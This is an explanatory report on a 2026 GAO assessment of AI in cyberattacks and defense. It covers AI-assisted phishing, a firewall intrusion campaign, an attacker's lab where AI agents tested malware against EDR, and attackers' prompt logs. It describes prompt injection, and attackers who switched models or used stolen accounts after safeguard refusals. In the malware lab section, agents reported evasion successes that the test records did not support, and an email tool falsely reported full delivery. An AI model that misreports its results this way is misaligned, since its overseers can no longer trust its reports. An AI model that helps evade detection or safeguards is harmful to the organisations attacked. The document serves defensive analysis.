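# The GAO's 2026 assessment of AI in cyberattacks and cyber defense

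## What the GAO report is and what it found

*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) is a report to the US Congress on how artificial intelligence strengthens both cyberattacks and the defenses against them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, published it on 20 November 2026 as GAO-27-108458. It is a technology assessment rather than one of the audits for which GAO is better known.

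The Budget and Accounting Act of 1921 created GAO to investigate how the government uses public money and recommend ways to spend it better. GAO is independent and non-partisan, and is often called the "congressional watchdog". Congress requests or mandates almost all of its work but, according to GAO, does not tell it how to do that work or what to conclude. In the 2026 fiscal year, GAO issued 663 products and made 1,173 new recommendations.

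Most of those recommendations come from audits, in which GAO compares a specific agency's work with a standard and tells the agency what to fix. For *Ransomware* (2022), GAO compared the joint work of the FBI, the Secret Service and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with seven practices for good collaboration. It found shortcomings on six of them and made three recommendations, which the agencies accepted. In a more recent audit, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, GAO recommended that three departments and the General Services Administration change their policies so that officials collect lessons from buying AI, and all four agreed.

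A technology assessment examines a technology instead of an agency, so GAO often has nobody in particular to instruct. GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) broadly defines the form as a balanced analysis of how an innovation interacts with society, the environment and the economy, including indirect or delayed effects. Congress set up a separate body for this work, the Office of Technology Assessment, under a 1972 law and defunded it in 1995. GAO began doing assessments in 2002, made the work permanent in 2008 and created its present science and technology team in 2019. That team lists assessments and audits as separate types of publication. An assessment may offer "policy options" in place of an audit's recommendations. According to the handbook, these options endorse no course of action and "are not recommendations". GAO staff are supposed to describe the advantages and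 drawbacks of each option without ranking the whole list.

For *AI and Cybersecurity* GAO asked four questions:

1. How has AI enhanced what attackers can do?
2. How do defenders use AI, and what do they gain from it?
3. What challenges do defenders face when they use it?
4. Which policy options could help?

*Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity Technology Assessment* is an entry in the project database of EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies. It gives the start date as May 2026. If that is right, the work took about half a year. The entry already lists the same four questions, though the last one was then about what options, "if any", could help.

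To answer the report's questions, GAO reviewed literature and agency documents, interviewed people from agencies, universities and industry, and held a multi-day meeting of experts from all three groups. For the fourth question, it also drew policy goals from executive orders, national strategies, federal laws and its own list of high-risk government programs. These methods are standard for a GAO assessment. A meeting of practitioners can identify the problems they keep running into, but it is a poor way to measure how large those problems are or how much of an attack's success is due to AI.

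GAO ran its own tests for a different report, *Artificial Intelligence*, publicly released on 18 November 2026. Its staff covertly tried four commercial chatbots and found that all four could provide information useful for planning a physical attack. The companies told GAO their products have improved since those spring tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

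### How an ordinary intrusion unfolds

GAO mostly discusses AI's use in attacks that people were already carrying out without it. An attacker, which GAO calls a "threat actor," is a person or group that breaks into or disrupts computer systems. Some attackers spy for governments, and many want money. One common way to get money is ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment to restore access.

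In 2022, GAO wrote that a ransomware attack "is not a single event but occurs in stages". GAO described four stages, IBM's *Understanding the adversary* has five, and TechTarget's *7 stages of the ransomware lifecycle* has seven. They differ mostly in where they divide the sequence. This section uses IBM's version, with an imaginary hospital as the victim.

The attacker first needs a way in. The hospital's attack surface, all the points at which someone can attack it, includes its laptops, email accounts, websites and remote logins. One of these may have a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its settings that an attacker can use. An exploit is the code or method that uses the flaw. Software makers remove vulnerabilities with updates called patches, but a patch protects the hospital only after the hospital installs it. The worst case is a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers can use before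 the maker has a fix.

Exploits were the entry point for 32% of the intrusions in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual report from Google's incident-response business, and have been the most common one for six years running. Attackers can also target staff through phishing, in which they send a message that seems to come from someone trustworthy, hoping the reader will give up a password or open a harmful file. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reported that voice phishing, which is done by telephone, came second in Mandiant's 2025 data at 11%, while email phishing continued to decline. Both percentages cover only the intrusions that Mandiant investigated and could trace to an entry point. With a stolen password, an attacker can log in as a nurse or an accountant unless the hospital uses multi-factor authentication, which requires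 a second proof of identity.

Once inside, the attacker establishes a foothold, for instance by installing malware (malicious software), so that patching the system or changing a password afterward does not end the intrusion. Some groups then hand their access to others, who continue the attack. The 22 seconds in Help Net Security's headline is how long this hand-off took.

**Exploring the network.** The attacker now looks around, collects more passwords and moves from one computer to the next, which is called lateral movement. The aim is usually to get an administrator's account, which gives access to nearly everything.

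The hospital has its best chance of noticing the intruder at this stage. It may run endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches individual computers and raises an alert when it detects signs of attack. But much of what an intruder does at this point looks like routine maintenance by the hospital's technicians, so EDR also produces false positives, alarms raised by harmless activity, and somebody has to sort the real alarms from the rest. Intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in Mandiant's 2025 cases, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had got inside a company.

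**Theft.** The attacker gathers valuable data and copies it out of the network, a step known as exfiltration. According to TechTarget, security software often first detects a problem at this step. A spy may well stop here, since they already have the data they wanted.

**Extortion.** An attacker who wants money then runs the ransomware. A hospital with good backups can restore its files and refuse to pay, which helps explain why attackers have been targeting backup systems more precisely. Many now also threaten to publish the stolen data unless the victim makes a further payment, which Rapid7's *Ransomware Explained* defines as double extortion.

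### GAO's findings on attack and defense

GAO's main finding about attackers is that AI lets them "magnify the reach and impact of traditional cyberattacks". The stages of an attack stay the same, but AI makes the work within them faster and more accurate, and lets attackers go after more targets at once. Much of this comes from generative AI, which produces text, code, images, audio or video from patterns learned in training. Attackers can use it to write good phishing messages and to make deepfakes, which are artificial recordings or images that imitate real people.

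GAO also describes an emerging trend of attackers using AI agents to carry out several stages of an attack on their own. An AI agent is an AI system that plans a series of actions and uses tools to carry them out with little human input. GAO cites two incidents from 2026, both taken from industry reporting, one involving stolen passwords and the other involving malware testing.

Defenders have used AI for longer than attackers. Security products have used various kinds for decades, especially machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. GAO regards the use of generative AI as new. Defenders use it to find vulnerabilities in source code and to process large amounts of network information quickly. They also build it into scanning tools, so that scans can account for newly discovered vulnerabilities and current network activity.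 GAO concludes that these uses expand what defenders can do and better equip them against the rising threat.

GAO's third finding, which qualifies the second, is that defenders have trouble using these tools. Most of the risks and challenges the experts raised concern generative AI. There are no widely accepted criteria for judging how good a generative AI system is at attack or defense, so a hospital, for example, has no agreed way to compare two AI security products.

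Generative AI can also expand the attack surface, because attackers can target the AI tool itself. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker places text in material that an AI reads, worded so that the AI treats it as an instruction.

The experts also raised problems with data privacy and data quality, technical problems in the design of generative AI, governance frameworks that have fallen behind the technology, high costs, a shortage of people with AI skills, and the difficulty of fitting new tools into existing systems. Multiple experts named fragmented regulation and insufficient data sharing as key challenges. On the web page for *AI and Cybersecurity*, GAO summarizes that the tools are difficult to test and that there is too little data and guidance on how to use them.

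In its summary, GAO says that attacks have become faster and more precise and that defenders have become more capable, but it does not quantify either change or say which side has gained more. It also refers to "multiple experts" without saying how many agreed or whether anyone objected. The list of challenges is probably the most reliable part, since the people who use and study these tools are well placed to know what gets in their way. A claim about how much AI has changed attacks across the whole economy needs other evidence.

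### The four policy goals and 16 options

GAO grouped its answers to the fourth question under four goals.

| Policy goal | Policy options |
|---|---|
| Address gaps in cybersecurity guidance and practices | Harmonize cybersecurity requirements; improve cyber threat information sharing; close gaps in AI-related privacy risks; improve application of fundamental cybersecurity practices |
| Address AI-related research gaps in cybersecurity | Expand research on how to adopt AI safely for cybersecurity; step up innovation and research in identity management for AI agents; expand AI testing environments |
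| Govern AI tools throughout their cybersecurity lifecycle | Establish a deterministic AI fallback capability for critical cybersecurity functions; require a person's authorization for consequential cybersecurity actions that AI initiates; acquire AI products under a risk-based approach; validate what AI cybersecurity tools produce, both before and during deployment; evaluate whether AI cybersecurity solutions add value; create a senior role to manage privacy risks from the use of AI; restrict autonomous and nondeterministic AI in consequential functions pending certification |
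| Enhance the cybersecurity workforce | Sustain workforce skills in current cybersecurity practices; strengthen AI expertise for the cybersecurity workforce |

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. Generative AI is usually nondeterministic, meaning the same input can give different outputs, because chance plays a part in how it produces an answer. GAO uses "fallback" to mean an alternative prepared in advance, such as rule-based tools or manual procedures, that keeps a security function running when its AI fails, becomes unavailable or produces results at odds with its intended use.

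GAO calls its 16 options a "menu of alternatives" and says the list is not exhaustive. A legislature could adopt one option and ignore the rest without rejecting any advice from GAO. The options are meant for policymakers, who include legislatures, government agencies, standards organizations and industry. Congress could pass a law to harmonize requirements, for example, while a company could decide by itself to have a person approve certain actions before its AI takes them. The options also vary widely in strength. Requiring a person's approval would leave an AI tool in service, whereas restricting some kinds of AI until they are certified could keep a tool out of important functions.

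Some press coverage missed this distinction. EconoTimes' *GAO Says AI Expands Cyberattack Reach While Aiding U.S. Defenders* (2026), published the same day as the report, correctly mentions 16 options but wrongly states that GAO "recommended backup arrangements for critical functions". A fallback is one of the seven options under the third goal, and the article's examples, rule-based tools and manual procedures, match a note in which GAO only defines "fallback". GAO would have directed an audit recommendation at a named agency, which could have agreed or refused, whereas policymakers are free to do nothing about a policy option.

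## How AI makes phishing and deepfakes cheaper

Before generative AI, phishing attackers could either send one generic message to a huge number of people, which cost almost nothing per person but rarely worked, or research one person and write a message specifically for them. The second method, called spear phishing, works much better but takes a skilled person a lot of time. Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath (2024) argued in *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* that AI ends this trade-off by making a personal message about as cheap as a generic one.

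### What AI changes

Much of the saving is in researching targets. AI can collect what someone has made public about their job, colleagues and interests, and turn it into a profile. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how attackers misused Gemini, Google's AI model, in late 2025. One North Korean group, which poses as corporate recruiters, used Gemini to profile people worth targeting in the defense industry and looked up specific technical jobs and their salaries. An Iranian group gave Gemini a target's biography and used the model to devise a persona or scenario that the target would respond to.

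Bad grammar and odd phrasing used to give many phishing messages away, but AI now lets attackers write fluently in languages they barely know and copy the tone of a particular workplace. A model can also exchange many believable messages with the target before the attacker sends anything harmful, a tactic Google Threat Intelligence Group calls "rapport-building phishing".

Scammers also use cloned voices and faces in phone and video calls. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes scammers who imitate a relative in distress, an executive asking for a wire transfer, or a celebrity endorsing an investment. Some people disguise their voices in online job interviews, generally to get access to the employer's network.

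People still do much of the work in AI-assisted scams. According to SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026), Eric Huber of TD Bank showed a security conference in August 2026 a tool that can clone voices and draft replies based on a victim's profile and the scammer's invented persona. Huber stressed that the tools help the person running the scam choose the most effective reply, but do not automate the scam. Many of the people using such tools are themselves trafficking victims, held in compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar and punished if they miss their quotas.

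### The study behind the 95 percent figure

GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), published in December, is a short overview of how people misuse generative AI. It is mostly about attackers getting AI systems to ignore their safeguards. GAO wrote that no current generative AI system is immune to this, partly because these systems cannot easily distinguish a harmless request from a malicious one. It also wrote that developers have focused more on performance than on security. Citing "one academic study", GAO reported that generative AI could cut the cost of phishing by more than 95 percent.

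GAO did not name the study. The likely source is a 2024 article by Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath, who wrote that automating the whole phishing process with large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "reduces the costs of phishing attacks by more than 95%" with equal or greater success. They did not show the calculation, and AI did less well in the experiment they described, which involved 112 people. Of those who received an email written by the model GPT-4, 37% clicked the link, compared with 74% for emails by human experts and 62% for GPT-4 emails that experts had edited. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2024), the full paper on the experiment, also describes a control group that received generic phishing emails.

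AI had caught up by the next experiment, which Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, ran in 2024 and published two years later. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They did not mention phishing or that they would record clicks. Each person was randomly assigned to one of four groups:

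| Type of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly edited (control) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The AI's research was accurate and sufficient for 88% of targets. It found the wrong person in 4% of cases.

AI-written emails clearly did better than the spam. It is harder to say whether they equaled the experts' emails, since each group had only about 25 people. For a group that small, a click rate of 54% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 71%. The experts also wrote one email meant to suit researchers in many fields, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person. In addition, a formatting error changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Those 11 had a click rate of 72%, which implies a rate of about 38% for the other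 13, so luck may have raised the experts' overall click rate.

The cost saving is easier to check. When Heiding and colleagues did the AI's work by hand for four targets, it took them about 34 minutes per target. That is about $19 of labor per email at the average US wage they used, $34.55 an hour, or $1.26 at their global average of $2.25. They estimated that an automated email costs about five cents, including one cent for the domain it was sent from. The saving is therefore 99.7% at the US wage and 96% at the global one, which makes GAO's figure plausible. Neither percentage includes the cost of building the tool, which they estimated at $16,120.

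These results are out of date as a measure of AI's abilities, because the main models in the experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old. More recent studies have mostly measured what people think of a message instead of whether they click. In the user study for *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written emails less suspicious than phishing emails from an existing collection. The more personal an AI-written email seemed, the less suspicious they found it (a correlation of −0.49). *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) describes a survey that asked people whether they would open the link in AI-written emails with four increasing amounts of workplace detail. The paper calls earlier findings on the persuasiveness of AI phishing "mixed" and warns that cheaper messages are not necessarily convincing.

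The story in a phishing email also matters a lot, whether a person or an AI writes it. In a 2017 field experiment reported in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), researchers sent eight versions of a fake phishing email to 7,225 undergraduates. On average, 13.3% clicked, but 37.3% clicked when the email threatened their course registration. A better story could likewise explain some of the gap between spam and AI-written emails in the 2024 experiment.

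### Why a cheaper message matters

AI can increase fraud even if its messages are no more convincing than a person's. An attacker makes money when the share of targets who pay is higher than the break-even success rate:

break-even success rate = cost per message ÷ gain per victim

As a hypothetical example, if a victim is worth $500 to an attacker and each message costs $1, the attacker breaks even when one in 500 targets pays. If AI cuts the cost to $0.05 per message, the break-even rate falls to one in 10,000.

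Suppose an attacker writes to 100,000 people and one in 2,000 pays, so 50 victims bring in $25,000. At $1 per message, the campaign costs $100,000 and loses $75,000. At $0.05 per message, the same campaign costs $5,000 and makes a $20,000 profit.

In a more detailed version of this calculation, Heiding and colleagues assumed that a successful scam brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to a successful scam. An expert writing emails by hand would make about $1.20 an hour more than in a job paying the global average wage, while someone using the automated tool would make about $98 an hour more. The tool would pay for itself after 9,878 targets.

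The 2.35% conversion rate is the model's weak point. They found no credible estimate of how often a click on a phishing link leads to a payment, so they used the typical rate at which clicks become sales in legitimate online marketing. The attacker would need 45,860 targets at the lowest rate they considered, 0.6%, and 2,832 at the highest, 7.9%. The model also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money. In the scams Huber described, that takes a long conversation, so cheap messages alone would not make them cheap to run.

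### Reported losses

The best official figures come from the FBI, which began labeling complaints as AI-related in its 2025 data. It counted 22,364 AI-related complaints, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

| Type of crime | AI-related losses, 2025 | All losses, 2025 | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
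| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support fraud | $19 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |

In business email compromise, the attacker typically poses as an executive or another trusted contact to get a company to send money. In other scams, someone imitates a loved one in distress, often with a cloned voice. These get a lot of attention, but victims reported only a little over $5 million in losses from them.

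The FBI does not give a separate total for deepfakes. Its AI label covers complaints with any "AI-related information", so the total can include both romance scams scripted by a chatbot and scams that use a cloned voice. The FBI says that many victims do not realize AI may have been involved, which would make the total too low. Some victims may also wrongly blame AI for an ordinary impersonation.

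Surveys produce a higher share. Gallup surveyed a representative sample of 5,173 US adults for *United States of Scams* (2026). People whose households were scammed in 2025 said AI or a deepfake was involved in 12% of cases, though Gallup cautions that victims may find AI difficult to detect. Only 13% of the scams were reported to the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement, so official complaint data miss most of them.

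According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America put the cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. This does not seem to be a separate measurement, because it is about seven times the FBI's AI figure, and the federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's total.

None of these sources can show how much money people lost because of AI, since a scammer who used a chatbot might have stolen the same amount with a handwritten script. The FBI has only one year of AI data, so it cannot yet identify a trend.

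### Defenses when a message looks genuine

If a fake can look perfect, people need defenses that work even when they believe it. The best defense against stolen passwords is a phishing-resistant login, such as a passkey or a physical security key. The user's device holds a secret that works only with the real website's address, so a copy of the site at another address gets nothing the attacker can use. Multi-factor authentication that texts the user a code is weaker, because a fooled user can type the code into the fake site too. The FBI still recommends multi-factor authentication wherever possible, particularly for webmail, remote access and accounts that reach critical systems.

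A secure login does not, however, protect someone who is tricked into sending the money themselves, as victims were in about half of the scams in Gallup's survey. The defense is to confirm the request through a second channel, such as by calling a number already on file instead of one given in the message. One woman told Gallup that her father, busy with payroll, got an email from an "employee" asking to change their bank details and immediately made the change. Calling the employee would probably have exposed the fraud, however well written the email was.

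The second channel has to be one the attacker does not control. Another of Gallup's interviewees sent $60 after getting a social media message from a friend's account that a scammer had taken over. If she had replied there to ask whether the request was real, her question would have gone to the scammer.

Making the check a fixed rule also helps, because people do not reliably think of it when they are hurried or frightened. An accountant in the same survey described her employer's rule that a second person must call to confirm the details before a wire transfer. She knew about payment fraud but still lost money to a fake advertisement on social media, where no such rule applied.

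Filters can reduce how many fakes reach people, and AI may improve them, but the results so far are uneven. Heiding and colleagues had two models judge 381 emails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all 51 of the AI-written emails from their experiment, while GPT-4o flagged only 15%. Claude raised no false alarms, but the test had only 18 legitimate emails, too few to rule out a false-positive rate as high as 15%, at which an office would soon turn the filter off.

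## What AI did in the two intrusions GAO describes

Attackers also use AI in parts of an intrusion other than phishing, and GAO gives two examples. In one, an attacker logged in to firewalls with weak passwords. In the other, an attacker tested malware against the security software meant to catch it. GAO describes each incident in two or three sentences without naming the company that investigated it.

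GAO's descriptions of the two incidents match two published investigations so closely that these are very probably its sources. GAO dates the password incident to February 2026 and describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services. Amazon's security researchers described such an attacker that month in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), published by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. The malware incident, which GAO dates to June, matches *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, by the security software company Sophos, down to the order of the AI agents' tasks. Both investigations contain details that GAO leaves out, and some of them change how the incidents look.

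### The firewall campaign

A firewall controls which traffic can pass between an organization's network and the internet. Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls also let staff connect from outside through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection to the internal network. Administrators manage a FortiGate through a login page, which some organizations leave accessible from the internet.

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker's software scanned the internet for exposed login pages and tried commonly reused passwords, which worked on devices without multi-factor authentication. AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a vulnerability in the firewalls. It thinks the attacker was one person or a small group, probably after money.

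The attacker copied firewall configuration files, which contain administrators' passwords, staff VPN passwords in recoverable form, and a map of the network behind the firewall. They used the passwords to enter internal networks. At several organizations, they then compromised Active Directory, the system that manages accounts and passwords in many Windows networks, and took the complete database of login details. They also targeted backup servers. AWS regards this as possible preparation for ransomware but does not mention any ransomware attack that followed.

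AI did much of the planning and programming. AWS found AI-generated attack plans with step-by-step instructions, expected success rates and time estimates. In one case, the attacker gave an AI service the full layout of a victim's network and working passwords, and asked how to get into computers they could not yet access. AI also wrote scripts to decrypt and sort the stolen configuration files, a tool to map internal networks, and dashboards to track the results. AWS says that this many custom tools would normally suggest a well-resourced development team.

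The tools were not very good. AWS identified the mapping tool as AI-assisted partly by its flaws, such as comments that only repeated function names and more attention to formatting than to functionality. The tool met the attacker's needs but failed in unusual situations.

AWS did not name the AI services. According to Risky Bulletin's *AI-driven hacking campaign breaches 600 Fortinet devices*, other researchers identified them as Anthropic's Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek. Assured (2026) describes a program called ARXON, which the attacker built to send data about a victim's network to these models and get back a structured attack plan. This is more automated than typing questions into a chatbot, but the attacker still had trouble when a plan did not fit the network.

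The attacker could not fix an exploit that failed, build a custom one or think of another approach. Their notes record repeated failures because the victim had patched the software, closed the necessary connection or used a version of the operating system without the vulnerability. At one organization, they concluded that the most important systems were "well-protected". When they met good defenses, they usually moved on to an easier victim.

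AWS therefore calls the attacker's work inside networks "shallow". That understates the damage at the organizations with weak defenses, since an attacker who has every password in a network can do harm without much ingenuity. In at least one case, the main administrator's password was either weak or the same as one stored on the firewall.

It is hard to say how much AI contributed to the campaign's success, because there is no version of the campaign without AI to compare it with. AWS judges that an operation of this size would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team. AI may have helped least with breaking in, since attackers have long used ordinary software to try common passwords on login pages. It probably helped more afterward, when the attacker had hundreds of configuration files to read and many unfamiliar networks to explore.

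The success rate is also uncertain. Assured reports that the attacker's logs covered over 2,500 potential targets in more than 100 countries, and AWS reports 600 compromised firewalls. These figures may not measure the same thing, but if they do, the attacker succeeded against about one in four targets.

GAO says only that the attacker compromised "several devices". If GAO means this campaign, that greatly understates the number and leaves out the case's best evidence for GAO's claim that AI extends the reach of attacks.

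GAO's account of the passwords also differs from AWS's. GAO says the attacker targeted devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, using credentials stolen in past incidents. AWS describes commonly reused passwords and does not say they came from earlier thefts. It says the attacker stole passwords from the firewalls after getting in, then used them to go further.

GAO's wording is closer to what Fortinet said about a different campaign, FortiBleed, in which attackers compiled more than 86,000 working logins for Fortinet devices in 194 countries. In SecurityWeek's *Fortinet Responds to FortiBleed Campaign*, the company says it believes the attackers were "reusing credentials from previous incidents" and guessing weak passwords on devices without multi-factor authentication. GAO may have mixed up the two campaigns, or it may have used another Fortinet statement, a March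 warning that attackers were using AI to choose targets and try common passwords.

The difference matters for preventing similar attacks, because a strong password is hard to guess but doesn't help once an attacker has stolen it. Fortinet traced the earlier thefts to three vulnerabilities that it had patched in December and January, so a customer who installed the patches but kept the old passwords could still have been at risk.

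### The malware test lab

Sophos discovered an attacker who had built a lab to check, before using new malware, whether endpoint detection and response (EDR) software would catch it. An unfamiliar computer had appeared in a Sophos customer's account and set off alerts about malicious files in a folder named "test".

The lab consisted of virtual machines, simulated computers running inside a real one. One had Sophos's EDR software, another had CrowdStrike's, and a third had none. The third machine was a control. If malware failed there too, the attacker would know that it was faulty rather than blocked by EDR. A fourth machine ran the server for controlling the malware. The attacker was also developing malware to get past Microsoft's Windows Defender.

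The attacker used Cursor, a programming tool with built-in AI, and gave written roles to several AI agents. One agent, which used the model Claude Opus 4.5, handled the core operations and set rules for the others. A second tested malware against the EDR products, while others wrote documentation, set up virtual machines and did other supporting work. The agents had instructions to:

1. read articles by security researchers and extract the attack techniques;
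2. match each technique to its entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods;
3. work out how to reproduce the technique and prepare the lab;
4. try it and report the result.

The lab's central program packaged malware in different ways to avoid detection. The attacker used it to develop nearly 80 modules that tested more than 70 techniques. The agents at first reported that most of the modules failed, but after several rounds of changes, they reported that almost all of them got past the EDR software.

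Sophos found that the lab's test records do not clearly support this claim but does not know why. The agents may have been wrong about their results, or the records may be incomplete. The 80 modules show how much the attacker tried, but it is unclear how many would have worked against a real victim.

Sophos also says that AI mainly coordinated the work and supported experiments, a smaller role than the list of agents might suggest. People reviewed the results and refined the malware in each cycle. Another part of the lab, which explored Active Directory, used no language model for reasoning, although it looked even more like an autonomous AI. It chose each step from a fixed set of actions, based on what the previous step had found. Investigators who see only the effects of such a tool on a victim's network could easily mistake it for an AI agent.

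GAO describes the agents' tasks accurately, but leaves out the human review and the doubts about whether the malware worked. Its table of incidents comes right after a sentence about AI agents that carry out several stages of an attack with minimal human input. A reader could easily take the lab for an example of an autonomous attack, although GAO makes no error, since it labels the incidents only as examples of attacks that use AI. The agents were helping people prepare for attacks, and their tests ran on the attacker's own machines. Better evidence of more autonomous attacks exists elsewhere, and Google Threat Intelligence Group described those attacks in November 2026 as having crossed "a significant threshold".

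The lab was still a real threat. Sophos linked the development work to known ransomware and data theft operations.

### What attackers' prompt logs reveal

Two incidents are too few to show how attackers generally use AI. In a broader study, *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (2026), Biasini and five colleagues at Talos, the threat research group of the technology company Cisco, examined records that attackers' AI tools had left behind. Programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini log the user's prompts on the computer where they run. Talos could study these logs because attackers had accidentally exposed them online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

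A prompt log is unusually direct evidence because it can show what the attacker asked for, what the model did and what went wrong. Without one, investigators often have to guess from a program's style whether AI wrote it.

Biasini and his colleagues found that people used AI mainly to write malicious software, expand criminal operations, and look for vulnerabilities. Many of those looking for vulnerabilities said they were working for bug bounties, rewards that companies pay for reports of vulnerabilities. Some were probably telling the truth. One followed the written rules of a real bounty program and produced more than 40 findings. In many other cases, Talos could not tell whether the person had permission to test the target.

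The individual cases show how uneven the results were:

| Operation | What AI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing passwords and access keys from websites | Turned public research on a known vulnerability into tools for scanning and theft | The attacker collected data from 54 systems, out of a list of 9,180 |
| Sending bulk email to find out which addresses were active | Built and maintained most of the system | Messages failed an authentication check throughout the recorded period, and Gmail began to limit them |
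| Testing the security of Brazilian websites, possibly with permission for some | Wrote and ran a password-guessing tool, among other things | About 1.9 million guesses produced no successful login |
| Watching live camera feeds without an account | Took more than 4,200 actions, mostly running commands | The AI found recordings that anyone could reach, but failed to take over the server |
| Mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers | Helped manage the attacker's servers | Up to 582 programs were mining at once |

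Like the firewall campaign, the mining operation relied on weak passwords. The attacker had access to 814 installations of a file-sharing program, most of which still used the default password. Although the attacker used AI for other work, Biasini and his colleagues found no conversation that directly connected AI to the mining software. An attacker may therefore be able to take over hundreds of machines without much help from AI, and the number of hacked firewalls doesn't by itself show what AI contributed.

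### Why skill still matters

Biasini and his colleagues found that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what they could do with AI. Beginners could make malicious tools that technically worked, but the tools had limited functions and the beginners struggled to improve them. Advanced users built sophisticated software. Axios reports that experienced attackers gained abilities such as automated discovery of zero-days, while beginners had trouble getting beyond building the tools for an attack.

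The person behind the bulk email system knew little about software but a lot about sending email, which was also a useful skill. They came up with several of the main design ideas and left the programming to AI, sometimes with no more instruction than "u do it". Much of the AI's work was fixing problems that its own earlier changes had caused. When the system reported that it had delivered all 2,050 messages it had sent, the operator was suspicious, but someone who knew less about email might have believed it.

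This finding is weakened by the fact that the researchers judged people's skill largely from the same logs and software they used to judge the results, so a person whose project failed was more likely to look unskilled. The firewall case provides some separate support, since that attacker had good plans from AI but could not adapt when they failed. Skill may matter less as models improve. If AI could reliably work out why an attack had failed, it would make up for much of what the firewall attacker lacked.

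Safeguards in AI models sometimes led to refusals but did not stop most of these people. One model would not run an exploit against a live website without written authorization, but the same user got help with other attacks in other conversations. Another attacker switched to a model without safeguards after a refusal. Biasini told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that models are "in a tough spot" because they also have to help professional security testers. Some attackers also seemed to avoid paying for AI by using accounts stolen from companies.

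### Evidence from careless attackers

All of this evidence exists because attackers made mistakes. The firewall attacker kept plans, source code and victims' data unencrypted on a server that anyone could reach. The malware lab set off alerts in the security software it was testing. The people in the Talos study left their logs exposed online.

Careful attackers are mostly missing from this evidence. A government spy agency, for instance, is less likely to leave its prompts on a public server. Careful attackers are also probably more skilled on average, so these cases may understate what AI can do for the best attackers.

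The same bias could also make attackers in general look more dependent on AI than they are. Attackers who let AI run their servers without checking its work may be more likely to leave those servers open. AI logs also cover only people who use AI. Biasini and his colleagues chose their examples to cover the range of what they found, so the examples cannot show how common each use is.

Amazon, Sophos and Cisco all reported failures and limits that made the attackers look less impressive. This makes their accounts more believable, because the three companies sell security products or services and have a commercial reason to make threats look serious.

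### What "magnify" means in these cases

GAO's claim that AI can "magnify the reach and impact" of attacks fits the firewall campaign well. With AI, one person or a small group could work on hundreds of networks in dozens of countries. In the malware lab, AI let the attacker try more techniques, but the effect on victims is unknown. Neither attacker needed a new kind of attack. The firewall attacker used well-known methods and free tools, and the lab's builder borrowed ideas from published research.

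A simple way to think about it is:

number of victims = number of targets tried × share of attempts that succeed

AI clearly helped attackers reach more targets, but the share of attacks that succeeded still depended heavily on the targets' defenses. In the Talos case, the attacker got data from about 0.6% of 9,180 websites. Such a low success rate can still be worthwhile for an attacker when software carries out the attacks, as with cheap phishing messages.

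This kind of magnification therefore threatens small organizations most. An attacker might once have ignored a local business with a weak firewall password because it was not worth the time, but can now try it along with thousands of others. Well-defended organizations will get more attempts too, but the firewall attacker generally gave up on such networks.

AWS and Sophos recommend familiar defenses, and GAO's policy options also include making better use of them. AWS advises organizations to take firewall login pages off the open internet, use unique passwords and require multi-factor authentication. Sophos recommends prompt patching, multi-factor authentication and widespread use of EDR. The firewall campaign is good evidence for AWS's advice, because it relied on targets that lacked those protections. The case for EDR is less certain, because the malware lab was set up to get past it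 and nobody outside the lab knows how often that worked.

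## AI agents that carry out several stages of an attack

The firewall attacker could not adapt when an AI-generated plan failed. An AI agent can do some of that adapting itself, because it gets the result of each action before choosing the next one. GAO describes a trend in which agents carry out several stages of an attack with minimal human input. Since November 2025, AI companies and security researchers have published much stronger evidence for this trend than the Sophos lab provided.

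### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by connecting it to a program, often called a framework, that can run tools such as a web browser or a network scanner. The agent then works in a loop:

1. It observes the situation: the framework gives the model its goal and what it has learned so far.
2. It plans: the model works out what to do next.
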